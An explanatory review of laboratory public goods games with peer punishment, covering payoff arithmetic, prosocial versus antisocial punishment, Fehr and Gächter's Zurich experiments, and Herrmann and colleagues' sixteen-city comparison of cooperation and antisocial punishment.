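# Prosocial and antisocial punishment in public goods games: the evidence across societies, groups and treatments

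## The public goods game and its punishment stage

A public goods game is a laboratory experiment on cooperation. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much of it to pay into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the members, regardless of what each paid. The group earns most when everyone pays in everything, but each individual member earns most by paying nothing. Economists use the game to model situations with the same conflict between individual and group interests. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) lists cooperative hunting, voting, paying taxes, recycling, neighbourhood watch and tackling climate change as examples.

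In many versions, members can also punish one another, which economists call peer punishment. After seeing what the others contributed, a member can give up some of her own earnings to reduce someone else's by a larger amount. Punishing free riders, who contribute little or nothing and still take their share, can sustain contributions that would otherwise decline. But some participants pay to punish the people who contributed most. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment in sixteen cities and found that participants in some places punished these high contributors about as harshly as free riders, while those in others hardly punished them at all.

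### Contributing

In the standard design, four players each start a round with 20 tokens, which are worth real money at the end. They decide simultaneously and anonymously, by computer, how many to contribute to a group project. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, a figure called the marginal per capita return (MPCR). Contributing a token therefore produces 1.6 tokens for the group but costs the contributor a net 0.6.

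A player loses a net 0.6 tokens for each token she contributes, whatever the other three do. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns her the most regardless of the others' choices. If all four contribute nothing, each ends the round with the 20 tokens she began with, but if all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32.

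According to Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight*, the game is a social dilemma only if the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is greater than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of players, and less than 1. With four players, the lower limit is 0.25. A contribution would reduce the group's total earnings if the MPCR were below that limit, and would increase the contributor's own earnings if it were above 1.

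### Punishing

After the contributions, each player sees what the other three gave and may assign each of them between 0 and 10 deduction points. A point costs the player who assigns it 1 token and takes 3 from the player who receives it, a punishment ratio of 1:3. All four assign their points simultaneously, and nobody learns who sent the points she received. A player's earnings for the round are then:

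**20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions − points assigned − 3 × points received**

Suppose three players contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The contributors have no other tokens, so they earn 24 each, while the free rider kept her 20 and earns 44. If each contributor then assigns the free rider 3 punishment points, the contributors drop to 21 tokens each. The free rider receives 9 points, loses 27 tokens and ends with 17.

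| What happens in the round | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes 0, no points | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The same, and each contributor assigns the free rider 3 points | 21 | 17 | 80 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

The free rider now has fewer tokens than the contributors, but the group has lost 36 tokens, because each punishment point takes one from the punisher and three from the target. The group is left with 80 tokens, the same total that four people who contributed nothing would have earned. Economists measure efficiency as group earnings after the costs of punishment, as a percentage of what full cooperation would yield. In this example it falls from 91 per cent to 63.

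The group recovers those 36 tokens only if punishment makes later contributions higher than they would otherwise have been. If the free rider contributes 20 from then on and nobody needs to punish again, the group earns 128 tokens a round instead of 116 and recovers the 36 in three rounds. If contributions had been about to fall to zero, the group would have earned only 80 a round without punishment, so it recovers the 36 in one round. In a one-round game, punishment is a pure loss to the group.

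The 1:3 ratio has no deep justification. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, a review of the literature on punishing cooperators, attribute its popularity to convention. In the experiment that Herrmann and colleagues adapted, from Fehr and Gächter (1999), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, each point instead removed a tenth of the target's earnings from the contribution stage, and the price of points rose steeply, from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten. A point therefore took 4.4 tokens from a free rider who had earned 44 but only 2.4 from a contributor who had earned 24. Under those rules, the three contributors in the example would have paid 4 tokens each for their 3 points and left the free rider with 4.4. Efficiency figures from the two designs are not directly comparable.

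The instructions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment never mentioned punishment. Participants read about a "project" and about assigning "points". When a participant used points to reduce a high contributor's earnings, the experimenter had not suggested that points were for disciplining anybody.

### How much punishment deters a free rider

A player who cares only about her own earnings loses 12 tokens by contributing 20 instead of 0, because the contribution returns only 0.4 × 20 = 8 tokens to her. Each punishment point she receives deducts 3 tokens. If these are her only two options, she will contribute 20 only if she expects contributing nothing to bring her at least 4 more points than contributing 20 would (at exactly 4, she is indifferent). The same rate applies to smaller amounts, since withholding 5 tokens saves her 3, as much as one point deducts.

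Punishment of cooperators matters so much because deterrence depends on the difference between the points that free riders and contributors receive. In the example, the free rider received 9 points and the contributors none. That gap is more than double what deterrence requires, and she ended with 17 tokens when she would have had 32 had she contributed like the rest. In another group, free riders might also receive 9 points, but full contributors 6. If the other three players contribute 20 each, a player who also contributes 20 earns 32 − 18 = 14, while one who contributes nothing earns 44 − 27 = 17. Free riding is again more profitable, although this group punishes free riders exactly as hard as the first group did. To restore deterrence, its members would have to raise the 9 points to 10, and each further point given to a full contributor raises the requirement by one. Every point reduces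 the group's earnings, whether it goes to a free rider or a contributor.

Herrmann and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why, in their data, low contributors who received points raised their contributions much less in some cities than in others. They also suggest that participants may differ in whether they feel ashamed when others punish them for giving little, in which case the same number of points would have a greater effect in one place than in another. The arithmetic can't be used to decide between these explanations.

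It also does not describe everyone. Many people are what *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) calls conditional cooperators: they contribute, even at a cost, as long as they expect others to. They do not need a gap of 4 points to keep contributing, but they do need some assurance that free riders will be punished, because they become less willing to contribute as others hold back. In a mixed group, punishment can therefore deter selfish members directly and keep conditional cooperators contributing by leading them to expect that others will contribute.

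### Partners, strangers and the prediction of no punishment

Most of these experiments run for several rounds, often ten, and the players know the number from the start. In a partners design the same four people stay together throughout, as they did in the sixteen cities. In a strangers design the experimenter reshuffles the groups each round. Fehr and Gächter ran both, usually with 24 people in a session. In a strangers session of that size, a player has a 1 in 1,771 chance of meeting the same three people again in the next round, but about a 36 per cent chance of meeting at least one of them. She would not recognise that person, since everything is anonymous. To remove any concern about repeat meetings, Fehr and Gächter added a "perfect stranger" treatment in which no two participants met twice.

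The difference affects what a punisher can hope to gain. If a punished free rider starts contributing, the punisher's own group benefits in a partners design, whereas in a strangers design the benefit goes to the free rider's next group. Experimenters therefore describe a strangers design as a series of one-shot games. The term can be confusing, because as Fehr and Gächter explain it, "one-shot" means that players have no future dealings with the same group members, though they may play the game many times.

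Standard theory in this literature assumes that all players care only about their own money, reason correctly, and know this of one another. In a one-shot game, it predicts that no one will punish, because a punishment point costs the player a token, returns nothing, and cannot change contributions that have already been made. Everyone can foresee this at the contribution stage, so the threat of punishment is empty and everyone contributes zero, as they would without a punishment stage.

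The argument also applies to partners, who play together repeatedly, if they know when the game ends. In the last round they are in the same position as players in a one-shot game, so nobody punishes and nobody contributes. Punishing in the ninth round therefore cannot raise contributions in the tenth, so nobody punishes or contributes in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Fehr and Gächter fixed and announced the number of rounds for this reason. They also shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so that even partners could not follow one person from round to round and nobody could earn a reputation. If participants still paid to punish, self-interest as the theory defines it could not explain why.

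### Two meanings of "second-order"

Suppose 5 points are enough to make a free rider contribute 20 tokens in the next round. Her contribution brings 8 tokens to each of the other three members. If one of them paid for all 5 points, that punisher comes out 3 tokens ahead, while the two who did nothing come out 8 ahead. In a strangers design, the punisher is down 5 and people in another group benefit. Effective punishment is therefore itself a public good, because everyone in the group benefits from it and each would rather someone else paid. Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2022), in *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, describe the same mismatch as an evolutionary puzzle, since the norm benefits the whole group but the punisher bears the cost of enforcing it.

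Sylwester and colleagues, citing 1986 work by Toshio Yamagishi, call punishment a second-order public good; the project itself is the first-order one. A contributor who leaves the cost of punishing to others is a second-order free rider. In the worked example, this would be a player who contributes her 20 tokens, assigns no points, and keeps 24 tokens, while the other two contributors pay to punish and fall to 21 each. If all contributors did as she does, the free rider would go unpunished and keep her 44 tokens.

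In second-order punishment, a player assigns points to another because of how that player punished, or because she did not punish. In one form, members punish second-order free riders, the players who stood by instead of punishing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called a norm that requires this a meta-norm. Such a norm might solve the second-order free-rider problem, but it also moves the problem up a level, because someone must now give up points to punish the bystanders. Some evolutionary theorists reply that punishment at the higher levels would be needed so rarely that the burden on punishers hardly matters.

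Players can also use second-order punishment against someone who has punished a cooperator, which would protect contributors. A punished player may also strike back at the punisher. This counter-punishment worsens the shortage of punishers because they stand to lose more by punishing. Kamei and Putterman trace the worry to John Locke, who thought that people hand punishment to the state because resistance makes it dangerous to those who attempt it.

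The standard design leaves almost no room for direct retaliation, because players do not know who punished whom. But a low contributor who has received punishment points may suppose, often correctly, that they came from a high contributor, and punish whoever is contributing most in the next round. Researchers call this blind revenge. This is one reason cooperators may be punished even when punishers are anonymous.

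### Prosocial, antisocial and perverse punishment

Herrmann and colleagues classify each act of punishment by comparing the punisher's contribution with the target's. If the target gave less than the punisher, they call it punishment of free riding, which other authors call prosocial punishment. If the target gave the same or more, they call it antisocial punishment.

Other researchers call punishment perverse when the target's contribution was high relative to the group average, regardless of what the punisher gave. Kamei and Putterman explain that the target does not learn who punished her, so she can only draw a lesson about her own contribution and how it compares with the others'. Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, set the cutoff at the average, so punishment is perverse if the target contributed the average or more and normal if she contributed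 less.

The two classifications usually agree, but they can differ, for example in a group whose members contribute 2, 4, 10 and 20 tokens, an average of 9.

| Punisher gave | Target gave | Target compared with punisher | Target compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | Prosocial | Normal |
| 2 | 20 | Antisocial | Perverse |
| 2 | 4 | Antisocial | Normal |
| 20 | 10 | Prosocial | Perverse |

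If the player who gave 2 punishes the player who gave 4, the punishment counts as antisocial because the target gave more than the punisher. But both are free riders, and the target may well conclude that she should give more. Punishment of the player who gave 10 by the player who gave 20 counts as prosocial, even though the target already gave more than the average and may conclude that generosity is not worthwhile.

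Under the rule that Herrmann and colleagues use, punishing someone who contributed the same amount as the punisher is antisocial. If two players both contribute nothing and one punishes the other, the punishment is antisocial even though its target is a complete free rider. Later summaries sometimes omit this detail and describe antisocial punishment as punishment of those who gave more; Kamei and Putterman do so in a footnote. The rule also means that a player who contributes zero cannot punish prosocially, since nobody can have given less, and that a player who contributes the full 20 can punish antisocially only by punishing another full contributor. The amount of antisocial punishment in a group therefore depends partly on how its contributions are spread.

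Some papers follow neither of these usages. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) uses "antisocial punishment" for punishment of the group's highest contributors, which is closer to what others call perverse punishment. Some economists have written of "spiteful" punishment, a term that implies a motive.

"Antisocial" does not. It describes the target, and leaves open both why the punisher acted and what came of it. She may have wanted revenge, or to come out ahead of the others, or, as Herrmann and colleagues themselves allow, to push the target into contributing still more. As for the effect, Sylwester and colleagues use the group in the table to make the point. In their hypothetical case the players who gave 2 and 20 both punish the one who gave 4, and she gives 6 in the next round. The player who gave 2 has then punished antisocially and, on their account, helped to raise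 a contribution. (How much of the rise was owed to her points the example cannot show, since the target received points from two people and could not tell them apart.)

"Altruistic punishment", a term that Fehr and Gächter made popular, is instead defined by its consequences. According to Sylwester and colleagues, punishment is altruistic if the punisher bears a cost and the target becomes more cooperative as a result. The same act can therefore be both altruistic and antisocial.

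## Laboratory experiments in a single population

People paid to punish free riders in laboratory experiments well before the standard design existed. In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi published an experiment with four-person groups in Japan, whose members could pay into a fund that fined whoever had contributed least to the public good. Members paid into the fund, and contributions to the public good rose. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 American groups and got the same main results. Members could not use the fine against a cooperator, because it always went to the lowest contributor.

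In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner let participants choose whom to fine. Their game concerned a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, where people are tempted to take too much rather than give too little. Eight people invested tokens in the resource, and the group earned the most if they invested 36 in total. Self-interested players would invest 8 each, or 64 in total, leaving the group with 39 per cent of the best possible return. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom 2002) reports that groups whose members had 25 tokens each did even worse, averaging 21 per cent. After ten rounds the experimenters let players pay a fee to fine anyone they liked. The return rose to 37 per cent, but fees and fines reduced it to 9 per cent.

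Most of the fines went to the heaviest users of the resource. Some seem to have gone to people whom the payer suspected of having fined her. Groups that could talk to one another once before using the fines did far better, with 67 per cent after costs, and those that talked and then voted to adopt fines reached 90 per cent. (The second figure covers only groups that chose the system, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.)

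Participants in these games may have punished others in order to earn more in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter point out that the groups stayed together for a number of rounds that the players did not know, and that each player could build a reputation. They designed their own experiment to remove both features.

### Contributions with and without punishment

Fehr and Gächter ran their sessions at the University of Zurich in early 1996 with 112 students, none of whom studied economics. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some started with punishment and others without it, and they learned about the second ten rounds only after finishing the first ten.

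| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Strangers, no punishment | Strangers, punishment | Partners, no punishment | Partners, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Final round | 1.9 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell, and by the final round 75 per cent of strangers and 53 per cent of partners gave nothing. This decline is typical of public goods games. In a survey of twelve earlier experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, players first gave 40 to 60 per cent of their endowment, and 73 per cent of them gave nothing at the end. With punishment, 82.5 per cent of partners gave all 20 tokens in the last round. In one group, every member gave nothing in the last round without punishment and all 20 tokens ten rounds later, with punishment.

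Explaining why punishment helps depends partly on why contributions decay without it. Participants may start out confused and slowly learn that free riding pays. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, instead attribute the decline to imperfect conditional cooperators, who want to give somewhat less than others do and so bring the average down. The Zurich data fit this explanation better than the learning one. When strangers whose contributions had fallen to about 2 tokens gained the option to punish, their contributions rose immediately and reached 13 by the last round. People who had learned to free ride would have needed some experience of punishment before they gave more. A fresh start cannot explain the rise either, since groups that began with the option to punish and then lost it cut their contributions just as promptly.

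The players had good reason to fear punishment. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, which under that experiment's rules removed about two thirds of her earnings from the contribution stage. Each token of shortfall drew roughly 0.4 points among partners and 0.24 among strangers. Partners who had given less than 20 tokens and received points gave more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. Among strangers, the figures were 78 per cent and 3.8 tokens. These percentages probably overstate the effect of the points, because there is no comparison group of equally low contributors who escaped punishment.

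The partners' results are less informative about altruism than about cooperation. In *When Punishment Pays*, Roberts (2013) argues from simulations that much of the experimental evidence comes from settings where punishers can expect to gain from punishing, as partners can. The perfect-stranger treatment rules this out. In its two sessions, each with 24 people and six rounds per condition, contributions did not differ significantly from those of ordinary strangers, and players still punished in the final round.

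In Fehr and Gächter's second well-known experiment, published in 2002, no two participants met more than once. Cooperation flourished when participants could punish and broke down when they could not, even though punishers could not gain from punishing. Fehr and Gächter concluded that altruistic punishment is key to explaining human cooperation, and that anger at free riders is its immediate cause.

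They had already used a questionnaire to measure that anger. Respondents imagined giving 16 tokens in a group where two others gave 14 and 18, and then meeting the fourth member, who had given 2. Their self-rated anger and annoyance averaged 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the others' imagined contributions were only 3, 5 and 7 tokens, the average fell to 3.8. Respondents who imagined being the free rider expected more anger, 6.3 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. None of the respondents had taken part in the main experiments, so the ratings cannot be used to link a person's anger to the points she assigned.

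### What punishment did to earnings

Higher contributions raised these groups' earnings only after several rounds. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups that could punish earned roughly 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Partners who could punish earned more than those who could not from the fourth round, and strangers only in the last two. By the end, the advantage was about 20 per cent for partners and 10 per cent for strangers.

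Fehr and Gächter did not report whether the late gains made up for the early losses. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman worked this out from the original data in a 2004 working paper, *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, and added two American experiments that Page and Putterman had run with other colleagues. The table gives their figures for average earnings, as a percentage of what subjects would have earned under full cooperation.

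| Experiment | Efficiency without punishment | Efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, partners, 10 rounds | 77% | 74% |
| Zurich, strangers, 10 rounds | 70% | 59% |
| Zurich, perfect strangers, 6 rounds | 69% | 52% |
| United States, partners, 10 rounds | 80% | 78% |
| United States, partners, 20 rounds | 77% | 81% |

Punishing was cheaper in the American experiments, where a player paid a quarter of a unit to take one unit from somebody else, so it is better to compare figures within a row than between rows. The difference was not statistically significant in either American experiment.

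The Zurich strangers contributed 11.5 tokens on average, which would have earned each of them 26.9 tokens a round if nobody had punished, but they earned only 19. Assigning and receiving points therefore cost the average player about 8 tokens a round. This was more than the extra contributions had brought in, so the average player was worse off even though contributions had tripled.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that ten rounds were too few, and in an experiment published in 2008 they compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, with and without punishment. According to Live Science's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, the experiment had 69 groups of three, 20 tokens a round, an MPCR of 0.5 and a punishment ratio of 1:3. The groups stayed fixed, and players knew how long their game would last. Yong's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (2008) reports that punishment raised contributions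 by about 3.6 tokens in the short games and 9.6 in the long ones. In the short games, players who could punish earned about 4.7 tokens a round less than those who could not, but in the long games they earned about 3 more.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of punishment. In groups of three with an MPCR of 0.5, each extra token that everyone contributes raises average earnings by half a token. In the short games, higher contributions therefore added 1.8 tokens to earnings, but earnings were still 4.7 tokens lower than without punishment, so punishment must have cost about 6.5 tokens per player per round. In the long games, higher contributions added 4.8 tokens and earnings were 3 tokens higher, so punishment cost only about 1.8.

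This is partly because a long game spreads the cost of the early rounds over many later ones. But Yong notes that even in the first ten rounds, people who knew they had fifty to play contributed more and punished less than people who knew they had ten. Gächter told Live Science that punishment in the long games worked mainly as a threat. The threat lost its force in the fiftieth round, when earnings fell steeply. According to a University of Nottingham press release, *The benefits of punishment* (2008), some people still paid to punish free riders in the last round, which Sefton attributed to emotion.

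The long games show that punishment need not cost more than it brings in, but they used small groups that stayed together and rules that favoured the punisher. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the fifty-round experiment offered its players a limited set of punishment strategies. More generally, the review *Punishment* observes that most experiments linking the option to punish with higher cooperation prevent punished players from retaliating. If they could retaliate each time, the cost of punishment might not fall as the game went on.

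### Punishment between two players

Also in 2008, Dreber, Rand and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about punishment in *Winners don't punish*, though they used a different game. Their 104 participants, from colleges and universities around Boston, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round a player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 (or 3, in a second version), or defect, gaining 1 unit and making the partner lose 1. Some participants had a third option, to punish, paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another.

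The option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 per cent of choices in the first version and from 43 to 60 per cent in the second, but did not significantly change average earnings in either. In the punishment games, the players who punished most earned least, and in the first version none of the five top earners punished. The most successful players responded to defection by defecting.

The payoffs make that correlation less surprising. A player gained 1 unit by defecting and lost 1 by punishing, so answering a defection with punishment always left her 2 units worse off in that round than defecting in return. Punishing could earn her more overall only if it made her partner more cooperative than defecting would have. It usually did not, and it sometimes led to mutual punishment. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*,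 found something similar in pairs where one player could punish more powerfully than the other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishment had no additional effect.

Dreber's experiment has limited implications for public goods games, because in a two-player game someone can respond to defection without punishing, by ceasing to cooperate, and this hurts only the defector. In a group of four, a member who withholds her contribution hurts the other contributors along with the free rider, and they may withhold theirs in turn. Peer punishment matters in groups because it can target one person. Players in Dreber's game also had to give up their chance to cooperate in any round in which they punished, whereas players in a public goods game can contribute and punish in the same round. The experiment is better evidence about feuds, because it shows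 how badly punishment can go when the target knows exactly who punished them and can retaliate.

In 2009, Wu and colleagues published two experiments that used the same kind of repeated two-person game with university students in Beijing. The option to punish left cooperation unchanged or reduced it. The limits of a two-person game apply here too, but they cannot explain why the results in Beijing differed from those in Boston.

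### How often high contributors were punished

Fehr and Gächter noted in a footnote that some punishment points went to players who had contributed more than average. They had reasons to treat this briefly. These players received far fewer points than free riders, and the number did not depend on how far above average they had contributed. The experiment also offered no way to reward anyone, so any keyboard error counted as punishment. Participants' answers to a questionnaire after the sessions suggested several other motives: very high contributors might find even an above-average contribution too small, some players wanted to earn more than the rest, and some free riders punished cooperators because they expected to be punished or already had been. None of this seemed to threaten the main finding, since contributions still rose.

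Cinyabuguma and colleagues counted these cases using a narrow definition of perverse punishment that included only points given to a group's highest contributor.

| Experiment | Share of all punishment that went to a highest contributor |
|---|---|
| Zurich, partners | 32% |
| Zurich, strangers | 8.5% |
| Zurich, perfect strangers | 12.5% |
| United States, partners, 10 rounds | 18% |
| United States, partners, 20 rounds | 18% |

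In a group of four with only one highest contributor, players who assigned their points at random would send that member a quarter of them. The strangers' figures are well below that. The 32 per cent for Zurich partners is probably less striking than it looks, because most of those groups ended up close to full contribution, and when three members tie at 20 tokens, almost any point goes to a highest contributor.

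Even so, the misdirected points did damage. When a Zurich partner was the highest contributor, each point she received was associated with a drop of about 1.2 tokens in her next contribution, while each point for the lowest contributor was associated with a rise of about 1. Part of this contrast arises because someone who has already given the maximum of 20 tokens can only lower her contribution. In the American ten-round experiment, Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimated that without perverse punishment, groups that could punish would have earned 0.3 per cent more than groups that could not, instead of 2.6 per cent less, though neither difference was statistically significant.

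The three economists also examined who was responsible for perverse punishment. In the American data, players who had been punished in the previous round accounted for 70 per cent or more of it, which suggests revenge but does not prove it. Revenge can hardly explain the 12.5 per cent among perfect strangers, who never met their punishers again. The economists concluded that most participant pools contain a few aggressively antisocial people, and that random assignment puts some of them in otherwise cooperative groups. On that view, perverse punishment was a trait of individuals, and there was no particular reason to expect much more of it in one city than in another.

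### One population at a time

Comparing the same Zurich students with and without the option to punish gives good evidence of how the option affected them, because hardly anything else changed between the two conditions. One other difference was that players without the option saw only the group's total, not each member's contribution. Fehr and Gächter ran two extra sessions to check that this made no difference to contributions.

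The results from those students may not hold for people in general. Fehr and Gächter's explanation depends on a mixture of selfish players, conditional cooperators and people who punish free riders, but it does not specify the proportions. If another population contained more people who punished high contributors, the same rules could fail to raise contributions. Experiments with students in Zurich, Nottingham or Boston cannot show how common such people are elsewhere. The students may not even be typical of their own cities, where most people are older and have spent less time at university.

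There were early hints that the population mattered. Yamagishi's American participants trusted others more than his Japanese participants did, and cooperated more when there were no sanctions. He had also predicted that the two groups would differ in how much they paid for a sanctioning system, but he did not find this. The students in Boston and Beijing reacted differently to the option to punish, which Wu and colleagues attributed to cultural attitudes. Cinyabuguma and colleagues, however, took the Zurich figures as a sign that perverse punishment was not peculiar to Americans.

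These comparisons are all weak evidence. The Zurich and American experiments differed in the endowment, the price of a punishment point and the amount each point deducted from the target, so a gap between 32 and 18 per cent may come from the rules as easily as from the players. Two cities or countries also differ in too many ways for anyone to say which difference matters. Separating the effect of the players from that of the rules required running a single protocol, with the same stakes and instructions, in many places.

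## One experiment repeated in sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues made that comparison in 2008 by running the standard design with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities and fifteen countries, with the same endowment, MPCR and punishment ratio everywhere. They wanted to know whether people from different societies cooperate and punish differently, and had not set out to study antisocial punishment. Earlier large cross-cultural studies had mostly used one-shot bargaining games in small-scale societies. A repeated game would also show whether groups in different places settle at different levels of cooperation.

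### Two games in the same group

Every participant played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in the same group of four. The rounds without punishment always came first (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010, *Culture and cooperation*). There were 280 groups, ranging from 10 in Melbourne to 38 in the Russian city of Samara. Group members react to one another over the twenty rounds, so most of the tests use the group as the independent observation. The average for Athens, for example, comes from 11 groups.

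Because the order of the two games was fixed, any change between them combines the effect of the punishment option with the effect of starting a second game with people one has already played with for ten rounds. Fehr and Gächter had instead let some of their Zurich participants start with punishment. The fixed order matters less for comparisons between the sixteen cities, since all of them used it, but it could still distort those comparisons if the first game left more ill feeling in some places than in others.

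To compare societies, the experimenters had to keep other differences between the participant pools small. They recruited only undergraduates, who were similar in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families and usually did not know one another. The proportion of women was similar in most pools. A questionnaire after the games recorded each person's background, so the analysis could adjust for some remaining differences. The experimenters followed procedures that Alvin Roth and colleagues had introduced in 1991 for cross-country economics experiments.

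Language is harder to hold constant. Drouvelis (2023), in *Cross-cultural experiments*, warns that the description of a decision affects what people choose, so experimenters working in several countries must word their instructions carefully. Even neutral wording may bring different things to mind. Gächter and colleagues mention an earlier public goods experiment in Kenya in which participants called the game "harambee", their word for community work, although the instructions did not suggest it. Participants in two cities can therefore face identical rules and still think they are playing different games. Herrmann and colleagues would count that as a difference between societies, since they were looking for any influence that people bring to the laboratory.

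### Who punished whom

Participants in all sixteen cities paid to punish free riders. In Boston, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had given 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens on someone who had given 11 to 20 less. These averages include the many players who spent nothing. The participant pools differed only weakly in how hard they punished free riders. After adjustment for the size of the shortfall, the round and the participants' backgrounds, differences this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if the pools were really alike, and economists usually require fewer than 5.

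Antisocial punishment also occurred in every pool, but its level differed significantly between pools (P < 0.001). It was lowest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and highest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some pools, people who had given at least as much as their punisher were punished about as harshly as free riders.

Most earlier research on punishment came from the United States and Western Europe, where antisocial punishment turned out to be comparatively rare. This helps explain why Fehr and Gächter could reasonably leave the matter to a footnote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues had suspected that most participant pools contain a few aggressively antisocial people. The sixteen-city data are consistent with this, but a few such people in each pool would not produce differences this large between pools.

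### Contributions and earnings

The table lists the cities in order of average contributions in the game with punishment. Contributions are out of 20 tokens.

| City | Groups | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 14 | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 17 | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St Gallen | 24 | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 23 | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
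| Nottingham | 14 | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 21 | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 15 | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 10 | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 24 | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 17 | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 38 | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 11 | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 13 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 16 | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 12 | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
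| Athens | 11 | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. They fell over the ten rounds everywhere except Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, where they were fairly steady. With punishment, the averages ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston, a spread nearly twice as wide. Contributions stayed near their first-round level in about half the pools and rose in the others.

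Cities with high contributions in the second game often did not have high contributions in the first. Before anyone could punish, students in Muscat, Samara, Minsk and Dnipropetrovsk gave more than students in Boston. Students in Melbourne gave the least, but their contributions almost tripled once players could punish. Differences between countries in general willingness to cooperate would not produce this pattern. The student pools differed more in how they played once players could reduce one another's earnings.

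The option to punish raised contributions in eleven pools, at least at the weak 10 per cent level of significance. Contributions did not change significantly in the other five, presumably the last five in the table, where the average moved by less than 2 tokens and in three cases fell. All the earlier experiments with fixed groups and similar rules in the United States and Western Europe had found that punishment increased cooperation, so finding no significant increase in some pools was new.

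Earnings differed between pools even more than contributions did. In the game with punishment, average earnings per round differed by more than 250 percentage points between the highest-earning pool and the lowest. Contributions can account for only a small part of this gap. Before deductions for punishment, a player earns 30.8 tokens at Boston's average contribution of 18 tokens, about a third more than the 23.4 she earns at Athens's average of 5.7. The rest must come from what players spent on punishing and lost by being punished. In the five pools where contributions did not detectably rise, these costs brought the groups no measurable benefit.

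### Antisocial punishment and cooperation

Herrmann and colleagues ranked the sixteen pools by average antisocial punishment and by average contribution in the game with punishment. The two rankings were almost opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. Pools with more antisocial punishment also tended to show a smaller rise in contributions between the two games (−0.76). The pattern does not depend much on how one classifies the targets. Fu and Putterman found a similar pattern, with a somewhat looser fit, when they plotted contributions against the share of punishment that was perverse instead of the share that was antisocial.

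Antisocial punishment might hold contributions down by weakening deterrence. For each pool, the researchers estimated how much players who had given less than the group average raised their next contribution for each punishment point they received. The estimate was positive in all pools but one, and significant in eleven. It tended to be smaller where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.87). We would expect this if antisocial punishment weakens deterrence, but differences in shame could produce the same pattern.

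The correlation with contributions may also arise because low cooperation leads to antisocial punishment. Pools with more antisocial punishment over the whole game had already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been punished (a rank correlation of −0.78). Players may have foreseen how others would punish. Gächter and colleagues cite experiments in Russia and Switzerland in which punishment differed between pools and participants anticipated the differences before they had any experience of the situation. Or something else about the participants, such as low trust in strangers, may have led them both to give little and to punish those who gave more.

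To separate these influences, Herrmann and colleagues analysed individual groups instead of the sixteen pools. They used the 273 groups in which contributions varied, and predicted each group's average contribution in rounds 2 to 10 from its average contribution in round 1, its average punishment of free riders and its average antisocial punishment.

| Change in the group | Predicted change in contributions, all groups | The same, with controls for the pool |
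|---|---|---|
| 1 token more in round 1 | +0.78 | +0.72 |
| 1 point more punishment of free riders | +0.52 | +0.48 |
| 1 point more antisocial punishment | −2.25 | −1.26 |

On these estimates, a group that started at 10 tokens and never punished anybody would go on to contribute about 12.8 tokens per member. One extra point of free-rider punishment, on average, would raise this to 13.4, while one extra point of antisocial punishment would lower it to 10.6. The loss in contributions associated with each point of antisocial punishment was more than four times the gain associated with each point of free-rider punishment.

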